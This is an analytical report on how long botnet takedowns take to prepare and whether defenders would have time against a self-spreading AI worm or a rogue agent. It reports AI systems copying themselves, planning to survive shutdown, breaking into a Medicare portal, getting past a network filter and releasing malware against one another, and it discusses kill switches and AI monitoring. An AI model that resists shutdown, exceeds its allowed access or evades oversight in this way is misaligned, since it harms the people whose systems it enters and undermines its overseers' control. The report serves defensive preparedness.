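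These orders also don't cover Denmark and Ireland, which do not take part in the system, or Ukraine and the United States, which were both important in the Emotet case. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let authorities provisionally begin some real-time measures, such as interception.

A joint investigation team, which several countries set up by agreement for one case, mainly speeds up the exchange of evidence. Its members can share findings informally as they work, instead of sending a series of requests, and complete the formalities later if a court needs them. The team doesn't find servers any faster, and the Cybercrime Convention Committee gives no figure for the time saved.

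Arranging simultaneous action is routine by comparison. Agence Europe's *European judicial cooperation* reports that Eurojust held 656 coordination meetings in 2025 and set up 16 coordination centres for simultaneous operations, or about one centre every three weeks. These figures cover all kinds of crime.

### Did the aims set the pace?

Police usually wanted evidence for trials, the operators' names, arrests and the criminals' money, as well as an end to the botnet. Watching for longer helped with all of these. Qakbot's administrators kept a ledger that covered 18 months of ransoms, and a shorter investigation might have recorded fewer payments. Police identified the suspects for a later round of Operation Endgame from Smokeloader's customer database.

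Evidence for a trial also has to meet formal requirements. The Council of the European Union describes searches conducted without the required witnesses and hearings that should have been under oath but were not. Sometimes prosecutors had to request the search or hearing again, and in the worst cases the investigation collapsed. An operation that only cuts off infected machines still needs legal authority, but it does not need a witness statement that will stand up in court two years later.

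The lead times partly support the idea that these aims determined the timing more than technical need did. The Avalanche takedown took over four years, including the wait to identify suspects, while the companies that disrupted Glassworm sought no arrests and acted within about seven months. But Google controlled one of Glassworm's channels, an advantage nobody had against Avalanche. Microsoft planned its TrickBot action in six months without waiting for arrests, after years of studying the botnet.

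Emotet is a better test, and it is evidence against the idea. The slowest job was mapping the botnet, which police would have needed to do even if they had only wanted to stop the malware. Stopping the malware was also hard to separate from investigators' other aims. Finding a suspected operator in Ukraine helped police take over Emotet's servers, and the FBI got both Qakbot's financial records and its encryption keys from its administrators' computers.

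Pursuing suspects therefore explains about a year of the Avalanche preparation, but probably much less of the time spent on Emotet. How much it explains for Qakbot is unknown, because the FBI has not said when it obtained the keys. In an emergency, police could skip tracing money, building a case for trial and waiting to strike several competitors together. They would still need access, a usable map, a tested tool and permission to use it.

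### The cost of striking early

Investigators who skip steps may also strike before they have finished mapping the botnet, which warns the operators. The operators may then change their keys or move their servers, and the investigators can lose access that took a year to gain.

Suppose a botnet does the same amount of harm every month. A partial strike stops it for two months, but the operators respond with changes that add six months to the preparation for the full takedown. The public then suffers four more months of harm than if police had waited. When harm is constant, an early strike reduces the total only if it stops the botnet for longer than it delays the full takedown. A worm that doubles every day does more harm as it spreads, so even a short interruption may prevent a great deal of harm.

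Actions against DDoS-for-hire sites show what operators learn from a takedown. These sites, also called booters, sell attacks that flood a victim's connection with traffic, starting at a few dollars a month. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of seizures. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters on 14 December 2022, and the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters on 5 May 2023.

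In the first wave, the operators had registered 88 percent of the seized domains in the United States, where the police could easily reach them. In the second wave, the share was 69 percent. After the first wave, booters that returned under a newly registered domain took a median of eight hours to get it working. The nine booters that lost their domains in both waves took a median of one hour the second time.

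The numbers are small, and the nine had already shown they were determined to continue, so they may always have been quicker than the rest. But at least one operator had prepared for an earlier round of seizures too. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a booter that lost its domain in December 2018 and moved to one its operator had already registered. Three days after the seizure, the new site was among the million most visited in the world.

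### How long the effects last

Researchers have measured two different things, whether a takedown caught everything it should have and whether the harm stayed down afterwards. Nadji and colleagues' *Beheading Hydras* mostly measures the first. Nadji and colleagues used records of domain lookups from a large North American internet provider. For each of three takedowns, they compared lookups of the domains that had been seized or sinkholed with lookups of other domains linked to the same servers, over 14 days around the action. They then calculated a ratio:

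improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the related domains ÷ median daily lookups of the targeted domains

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed busy parts of the botnet. For related domains that known malware had contacted, the ratio was 0.91 for Kelihos, 0.98 for a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit, and 13.8 for 3322.org. The first two operations caught most of what was then known, while the third missed much of it. When the researchers counted domains with a bad reputation instead, the ratios rose to 5.7, 3.9 and 19.0. These figures are less certain because some of those domains may have been harmless or belonged to other criminals.

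A complete seizure did not guarantee that a botnet would stay down. Nadji and colleagues judged the Kelihos takedown largely successful, but new versions soon appeared, perhaps with help from a peer-to-peer backup the researchers found in the malware.

The booter studies measure the harm itself. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the effect of the FBI's seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018. The researchers bought attacks against their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looked like, then examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily. APNIC explains that the seizures removed the websites, but the misconfigured machines that booters use to amplify attacks probably stayed online.

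Vu and colleagues had much more data on the 2022 and 2023 seizures. They counted attacks in four ways and fitted a statistical model that allowed for trends and seasons. The first two rows in the table come from decoy servers that imitate the machines booters misuse. The third comes from NETSCOUT, a company that helps customers block attacks, and covers only attacks over UDP, an internet protocol that booters often exploit. The fourth adds up the totals that booters advertise on their websites. Each percentage is 1 − e^β, where β is the model's coefficient for the event.

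| Data | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Drop in the model (95% range) | Change at Christmas 2021, without a takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) | 37% drop |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) | 24% rise, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, UDP only | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (5–26%) | 18% drop |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5–20%) | 9% drop, not significant |

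All four sources show a drop in attacks after the first wave. In two of them, though, attacks had fallen about as much the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown (last column). Vu and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. The drop lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any source.

The effect on the booters lasted longer. After the first wave, 23 of the 48 never returned. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, but their new domains attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. All 11 booters hit by the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Attacks recovered anyway, partly because new booters opened. Two large services, which together accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves.

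Advertising worked better for a while. Vu and colleagues describe how, from December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Microsoft's action against TrickBot and the Dutch seizures of StealC servers also relied on sustained effort.

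Six weeks also matches the figure in the spam study that Ife and colleagues cite. The booter results do not contradict that study's finding that seizures have the longest-lasting effects, because police in those cases seized mainly web addresses, which an operator can replace within hours. Emotet's operators also lost their infected computers, and they stayed away far longer.

### The operations nobody hears about

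All these comparisons depend on operations that somebody chose to publicise. The abstract for *Revisiting Takedowns*, a 2014 USENIX conference session whose leader also co-wrote *Beheading Hydras*, says that only a handful of botnet actions could be objectively evaluated and judged a success. The press had celebrated short-term gains, while network operators often had to deal with the aftermath of failures.

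It is hard to say how much preparation an operation needs if police publicise only their successes. Suppose they try 40 quick operations, of which ten succeed, and ten slow ones, of which six succeed. Outsiders would see ten quick successes and six slow ones, and may conclude that speed works better. But 75% of the quick operations failed, compared with 40% of the slow ones.

The published lead times are probably too short as well, because they leave out investigations that are still running and those that police gave up after years of work. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's finding about abandoned requests suggests that police give up many investigations. Even successful operations can be hard to check. The court orders for all three takedowns that Nadji and colleagues examined were originally sealed, and the one for 3322.org let Microsoft add domains later, so the list of targets was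 not final.

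## Would a new autonomous AI threat leave defenders without lead time?

Takedowns that took years to prepare and worms that spread within minutes together suggest a pessimistic argument about AI systems that attack or spread without continuing human direction. It has four premises:

1. Successful takedowns needed long preparation.
2. Most of that preparation was specific to one known target, so nobody could have done it before the target existed.
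3. A new AI threat would spread, or make itself hard to remove, before defenders could prepare against it.
4. Nothing that defenders set up beforehand could make up for the missing preparation.

If all four premises are true, defenders facing such a system for the first time would have to act without a map of it, a tested tool or legal authority, and would probably fail. The fourth premise, about standing preparation, matters only if the first three are true.

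### How much time defenders need

The first premise is true of the large police operations but overstates how long it takes just to stop a botnet. Defenders organised against Conficker in two weeks and disrupted Glassworm and Kimwolf within about seven months. For the third premise to be true, an AI threat would therefore have to establish itself within weeks or a few months, not just within two years.

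The operations against Glassworm and Kimwolf had help from companies whose services the botnets used, but such help may be missing next time. A worm that carried its own AI model and communicated only with its own copies would be more like Sality, where defenders had no such company to turn to, so the longer lead times may be the better guide.

The second premise is mostly right, since the servers, keys and suspects differ from one botnet to the next. But unlike ordinary malware, an AI threat may be built on a model that existed long before the attack. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), so defenders could learn some of a threat's behaviour from the model in advance.

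### What the experiments found

Researchers at Fudan University ran two early tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they tested two language models, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) extended the test to 32 systems, of which 11 copied themselves when prompted. More capable systems did better. The researchers also describe cases in which a system copied itself elsewhere without explicit instructions, or planned how to survive a shutdown command.

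A worm has to break into other people's machines, which is harder than copying files on a computer it already controls. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, added that step. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks* (Basckeira, 2026) reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. A smaller Qwen model reached 33 percent while running on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

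The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a prototype worm and released it inside a closed virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, and software that supplied the model with information and ready-made tools. The researchers ran it 15 times for seven days each, without human help. On average, it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network.

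WannaCry could use only the flaws its authors chose, so a patch for those flaws stopped it. The prototype worked out a separate attack for each machine. It could also use flaws published after the model's training ended, because it had access to public descriptions of them. Against three machines with such flaws, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine, ran no antivirus software or active firewalls, and let every machine reach every other. Even so, more than half of the individual break-in attempts failed, mostly because the model wrote faulty code, and the worm succeeded overall because its copies kept making new attempts.

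The copies also drew on a pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have on its own. In a separate test, it set up a working model on a newly captured GPU machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts. The prototype was also weaker than a criminal's worm might be, because the researchers left out features for hiding and used a model that was not among the best even at the time.

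Outside experts took the prototype seriously but did not treat it as an emergency. One told Fortune (2026) that it was a warning sign rather than a surprise, and that companies' monitoring and login barriers could change the outcome dramatically. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not work directly on the study, called the prototype a "wake-up call" in an interview for *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). He added that AI can also help defenders fix the weaknesses such a worm would use.

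### Anthropic's warning about household devices

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models may be only months from being able to spread across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match this by the end of 2026.

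Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) relays the results of a closed test in which GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers call this an upper bound because they had left a maintenance connection open without a password. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers* (2026) also stresses that the tests left out some security steps.

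For cheap television boxes, though, the missing password may not be much of a simplification, because many of the boxes Kimwolf targeted shipped with a similar tool open to anyone. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it sounds. Kimwolf supports that view, since criminals have already built a huge botnet from these devices without an AI model running on them. An AI worm might add the ability to figure out unfamiliar devices by itself, which Zhou and Freeman consider the main difference from ordinary malware.

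### How fast it might spread

The prototype took about five days to reach half the test network, growing from one machine to 16. That is four doublings, or one about every 30 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices. The table shows how long the worm would take to grow from a single machine if it never ran short of vulnerable targets.

| Doubling time | Time to 1,000 machines | Time to a million machines |
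|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 12 days | 25 days |
| 3 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |

Even with weekly doubling, the worm would reach a million machines in less than five months, about as long as defenders took to disrupt Kimwolf. With the shorter doubling times, it would reach that size well before any of the police operations would have been ready. An attacker who started from an existing botnet of 1,000 machines would need only half as long.

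But doubling may be the wrong model. In the experiment, growth looked closer to linear at first and then slowed. A worm infecting a steady three machines a day would take about 11 months to reach 1,000. A network of 33 machines is too small to show which curve a real outbreak would follow, and how long defenders have depends heavily on that curve.

Hardware limits are a reason to expect slow growth. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. Guan and colleagues' worm queried its model hundreds of times for each target. If a target took 300 queries of 300 tokens each, the 15 boxes would need between two and three days to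 attack one machine. Smaller models are faster but make more mistakes, and better chips will shorten these times.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) conclude that the main obstacle for worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry, is finding what they call an elite exploit. This is an attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no mistake by the user. In a small survey of security experts and forecasters, the median expert expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a dramatic improvement in 2026.

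Guan and colleagues' worm relied on ordinary weaknesses and needed no elite exploit, so the two studies describe different dangers. An AI model could help somebody write a conventional worm that spreads in minutes and needs no AI after its release. Such a worm would leave defenders no lead time, but Slammer left them none in 2003 either. A worm that reasons about each target would be slower, and whether it could spread widely depends mostly on how many reachable machines have ordinary weaknesses and nobody monitoring them. The third premise is plausible but unproven for an AI worm. The evidence is consistent with both an outbreak that outpaces every police investigation and one that stops in the first well-defended network.

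### Reasons it may be harder to stop than a botnet

The Palisade paper distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) that copy themselves on their own initiative. If an agent did this, the police would have nobody to arrest, except perhaps whoever had been running it carelessly.

There is less evidence for the second case, but an Anthropic experiment is relevant. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the company gave three copies of the same Claude model competing goals for rewriting a shared program, and the copies released self-replicating malware against one another. An agent can release such malware without copying itself, but the experiment suggests that self-replicating code could escape without any criminal intending it.

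Losing the chance to arrest someone might matter less than losing access to the operators' computers. The FBI took down Qakbot without arresting anyone, but access to such computers helped police take over both Qakbot and Emotet, and a worm that made its own decisions might not have any. But it would also have no criminals to rebuild it, as Emotet's did. Defenders would still have to remove nearly every copy, because surviving copies of Guan and colleagues' worm could recapture cleaned machines.

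An AI worm could also change in response to defenders. CrowdStrike could spend years studying Sality because Sality's operator could not update the protocol. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attack or a copy failed, although the researchers had not asked it to. A filter that recognised one version might miss the next. Rewriting could also ruin the worm, since small models write a lot of faulty code and a broken copy stops spreading. No experiment has yet tested such a worm against defenders who were also changing their methods.

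The third worry is that the worm might detect investigators' monitoring. An AI system with full control of a machine could look for signs of it, and if the worm's copies shared what they found, one discovery could alert them all. This remains speculation, and police can also record a machine's traffic elsewhere on the network, as they did with Emotet, which software on the machine can't easily detect.

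### Reasons it may be easier

An AI model needs more computing power than botnet malware, which runs on almost anything. Guan and colleagues designated only five of their 33 machines as having GPUs, and copies of the worm on the others had to send their queries to a machine that had one. They stress that the worm could shift its work to other GPU machines if some failed, but it would still need at least one. Defenders who found all the GPU machines could cut the other copies off from their model, much as police cut Emotet's victims off from its central servers.

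An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argues that a leading model is also too large to feasibly spread this way at present, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would probably attract attention. The expert considers criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks a more realistic worry for now.

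Both advantages shrink with small open-weight models. At four bits per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, which is more than ten million times the size of Slammer but no larger than many downloads. Anthropic's tests suggest that such models can run on household devices, so defenders would have to find far more machines than a few expensive GPUs.

If an AI system rented its servers, police could also try to stop it by tracing or freezing its payments, as they did with Qakbot's wallets. But a worm on captured machines has no rent to pay, and Guan and colleagues put the attacker's added cost for each new infection at zero.

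An attacker could also use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and answers requests over the internet. The developer could then close the account, possibly within minutes of identifying it, and the worm would lose its ability to reason. Guan and colleagues avoided hosted models for this reason and conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would not have stopped their worm.

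Developers also know their models better than anyone knows a new botnet. They have records of how a hosted model behaved and can test which measures stop it. The developer of an open-weight model can test it too, but can't recall the copies or see how people use them. However, defenders have the same access to an open-weight model as the attacker, so they could build imitation worms in a lab and study them before an outbreak.

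How well this would work is uncertain, because a model's performance depends so much on the software around it. In earlier evaluations, small models had seemed too weak for this kind of attack. Guan and colleagues got a small model to work by giving it missing information and better tools, so defenders who had tested only the model would have underestimated it. Defenders would still need to capture a copy of the attacker's software, as they do with any malware.

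Against small open-weight models, the defenders' best remaining advantage is that these models are slow and unreliable. Saxton gave a one-billion-parameter model control of three devices at home, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. That model is far weaker than the ones in the worm experiments, but such errors matter when a worm must complete a long series of steps. The Palisade paper warns that these limitations are not permanent, because small models are improving quickly.

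### The Medicare breach

Defenders can't begin preparing for a threat until they know it exists. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

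Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
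| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which helps explain the first 54 days of delay. The next 29 are harder to excuse because the company already knew about the breach. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public and sat there for almost 36 hours. Staff then needed four days, including a weekend, to confirm the problem. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the prime minister's anger at OpenAI, but the government also took nine days to pass the news from one agency to its own leaders.

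The known harm was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, at that stage, nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept a way back in. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

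The same delays would have done far more harm if the threat had been spreading. If there had been one copy on 19 June and the number had doubled every week, there would have been about 3,700 copies when OpenAI sent its email and 9,000 when the prime minister's office found out. More copies would have been added during the nine days the email was inside the government than in the 83 days before it was sent.

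This comparison understates the warning defenders would get of a worm, which is much easier to detect than a single break-in. A worm probes thousands of networks, and some of them contain decoys like those that gave early warning of Kimwolf. Long silences like the one in the Medicare case are more likely with an AI system that stays on a few machines and keeps itself running there. Such a system might become hard to remove without ever growing fast enough for anyone to notice.

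Anthropic, like OpenAI, found out late. It searched about 141,000 records of Claude's work for cases in which the model might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed some records, in which the company later found a fourth incident, from January, at least six months after it happened. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. Both companies were slow even though they had records of their own agents' actions. No developer has such records to search if somebody runs an open-weight model on stolen machines.

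## Standing preparation that could replace lead time

Defenders may not get months to study a new AI threat, but they can do some of the work before it exists. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) showed that a worm could spread much faster than Code Red, and proposed preparing for such worms with a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control" that would detect outbreaks, analyse new worms, help to fight them and study how future ones might spread. National cybersecurity agencies, police, security companies and charities now share much of this work, though no single centre does it all.

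### Watching for a threat nobody has seen

The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet every day for exposed machines, keeps sinkholes running for old botnets and sends network owners free reports. Defenders therefore have some of the mapping done before an outbreak. If a worm uses a known weakness, they can use the scans to estimate how many reachable machines have it, which is the N in the formula for a worm's speed. Because the reports already go to network owners, nobody has to work out whom to warn during an outbreak.

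Scans reveal little about an AI agent on a rented server, because from outside it may look like any other customer's software. The hosting company is better placed to notice the agent, particularly if it checks its customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments and companies share more information, including by tracking computing resources.

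Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to rent machines and would leave police a trail of payments to follow. But an agent could use a stolen identity, and a worm that captures other people's machines doesn't need to rent any. The checks would also collect data about many innocent people.

Defenders still cannot draw the map itself until there is a target. They also disagree about what to look for. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

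### Removal tools and off switches

Police can reuse much of the work on a removal tool. They can keep test computers with many different configurations, code that has already passed review, and a procedure for checking a new file before they send it out. AI tools can shorten malware analysis, as Microsoft found with Amadey and StealC. Defenders could also collect digital fingerprints of popular open-weight models, so that a scanner on an infected computer could recognise the model file. But an attacker could defeat a simple fingerprint by changing a few weights. Defenders also still have to adapt the final removal tool to the actual threat.

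A developer that runs the model on its own machines has the much simpler option of switching it off. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. An incident on 20 September 2026 gives some idea of how long those steps can take. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped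 automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

If the employee had decided to stop the run immediately and a 35-second system had worked, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 42 minutes. An agent trying to copy out a 500-gigabyte model over a connection of one gigabit a second would need about 67 minutes, so only the faster response would interrupt it. A faster connection or a smaller model would shrink this advantage.

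Control Room covers OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so it can't stop a copy that somebody else is running. Even a company's own models may be hard to switch off once customers use them. Stan relays a Bloomberg report that large models run across data centres built to avoid single points of failure, and that the developer may not control every centre. California's governor signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. Those checks matter because OpenAI's automatic stop failed when the company needed it.

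### Faster access to evidence abroad

The biggest recent change in European law is the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. Since 18 August 2026, it has let an authority in one member state send an order directly to a service provider's contact point in another, without going through that country's authorities in the usual way. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* gives the deadlines as ten days for most requests and eight hours in an emergency. By comparison, a European Investigation Order can take 120 days. *Data Disclosure*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, lists hosting companies and domain registrars among the businesses that must comply.

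Police can also order a provider to preserve data while they prepare a request for it. The provider must act immediately and keep the data for at least 60 days, according to Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026). Such an order is useful against an agent that deletes its rented servers when it moves on.

Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* explains that the Regulation covers only evidence already stored when the order arrives. This is a serious limit because investigators mapped much of Emotet by listening to live traffic, and they would still need another legal route for that. The orders also don't let anyone switch off a server.

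The eight-hour deadline may not be available either. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) says the deadline is for emergencies involving an imminent threat, such as one to a person's safety. An agent that has shut down a hospital should qualify, but one that is still quietly renting servers may not, even though police have the best chance of removing it at that stage.

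The system was also incomplete when it started. A week before the start date, ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* reported that most member states had not finished the accompanying national laws and that the official system for sending orders was not ready, though the rules allow orders to be sent by other means. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands, which hosted two of Emotet's three main servers. The Regulation does not apply in Denmark.

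The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, would extend similar methods beyond the EU. It lets authorities request subscriber details directly from a provider in another country and, in an emergency, request stored data through round-the-clock contact points. But it applies only between countries that have ratified it, and its definition of an emergency also requires an imminent risk to someone's life or safety.

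The German "hybrid" order against Emotet is the most useful model for action against the servers themselves, because it covered systems that police had not yet found. Lawyers could draft such an order in advance and leave blanks for the facts. A judge would still need evidence about a real case before signing it.

### A proposed American shutdown power

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

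The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is quick by legal standards, but a worm that doubled every day would grow by a factor of about 33,000 in that time. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

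### Partners who already know each other

Synchronising the partners is the easiest job to prepare, because much of it doesn't depend on the target. Since 2014, Europol's Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce has had cybercrime officers from several countries, including the United States, working in the same building in The Hague. The partnerships behind Operation Endgame have also carried over from one round to the next.

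EU governments adopted the EU Law Enforcement Emergency Response Protocol for sudden attacks after the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017. It gives Europol a central role and sets out the steps from detecting a large attack to closing the case. But it applies only to malicious attacks that are suspected to be criminal, and excludes human error and system failures. If an AI agent started spreading without anyone intending it, officials might spend the first hours arguing about whether the protocol applied.

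RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise suggests that identifying the attacker could hold up the response too. Participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about one week later. Identifying the attacker was a key need because it shaped what participants could ask of other countries. The designers chose the one-week interval, so it isn't evidence of how long identification would really take. But if the agents spread like Guan and colleagues' prototype worm, whose numbers doubled about every 30 hours, they would grow by a factor of nearly 50 in a week.

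Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers agree on escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. The NHS's unrehearsed plan for cyberattacks shows why rehearsal matters.

### An agent on rented machines in three countries

A hypothetical case shows how much time these arrangements could save. Suppose a German hosting company tells police that an AI agent is running on one of its servers without human direction. The agent has rented two more machines, one from a French company and one from a small American company with no contact point in the EU. It uses an open-weight model, so no developer can switch it off. Police can find each machine only from the previous machine's records, and the agent doesn't notice the investigation.

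Times in the table are counted from when the police learn of the first machine. "Older procedures" means a European Investigation Order for France and ordinary legal assistance for the United States.

| Step | Older procedures | New arrangements, ordinary deadline | New arrangements, emergency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the German host | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | Assumption |
| Analysing three sets of records | 6 days | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | Assumption: AI tools and a standing team save three-quarters of the time |
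| Records from the French host | 120 days | 10 days | 8 hours | Maximum times in EU law |
| Records from the American host | 180 days | 10 days | 1 day | Low end of the usual range for legal assistance; the shorter times assume that the FBI opens its own case |
| Agreeing on joint action | 30 days | 1 day | 1 day | Assumption |
| Having the machines switched off | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours | Microsoft's better results against TrickBot |
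| Total | About 11 months | About 24 days | About 5 days | |

Nearly all the time saved comes from getting foreign records faster. Even if the assumptions about analysis and joint action are far too optimistic, the new arrangements would still save months.

The first column is rather pessimistic, because countries often answer before the deadline and the FBI could have opened its own case under the older procedures too. If police knew about all three machines from the start, they could send both foreign requests on the same day, which would cut the total to about seven months. The last column is optimistic, because it assumes that a judge accepts there is an emergency, the French host has its procedures ready, and an American agency drops other work. The 24-day figure is probably the better guide for an agent that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

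Whether 24 days is fast enough depends on how the agent grows. If it doubled its machines every week, three would become about five in the five-day version and about 31 in 24 days, which would give police a larger but still manageable case. If it doubled them every 30 hours, it would have about 47 after five days and more than a million after 24. Somebody would almost certainly notice the bill for renting a million machines, but a worm on captured devices has no such limit. Police would also need records for each new machine, so they might never catch up.

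The periods in the table also start late. In the Medicare case, a 15-day reporting rule like the one in the American bill could have cut about half of the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach after noticing it, but none of the time before that. For a quiet agent, better detection might save more time than any faster court order.

### If local measures fail

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. It considers three drastic measures and finds none of them reliable.

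One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with pauses in between. Metal-sided buildings without windows weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

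Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would be hard for one country to do. The most practical target is the domain name system. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are based in the United States. If the servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. But software that already has numerical addresses doesn't need lookups, so this defence might not have stopped even Emotet.

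The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would use up the computing power it needed, and others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more promising, partly because their owners could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its resources. The tools remain speculative, and a program autonomous enough to defeat the rogue AI might be hard to control afterwards. It would also break into innocent people's computers on such a scale that the objections would be far more serious than those to the Emotet file.

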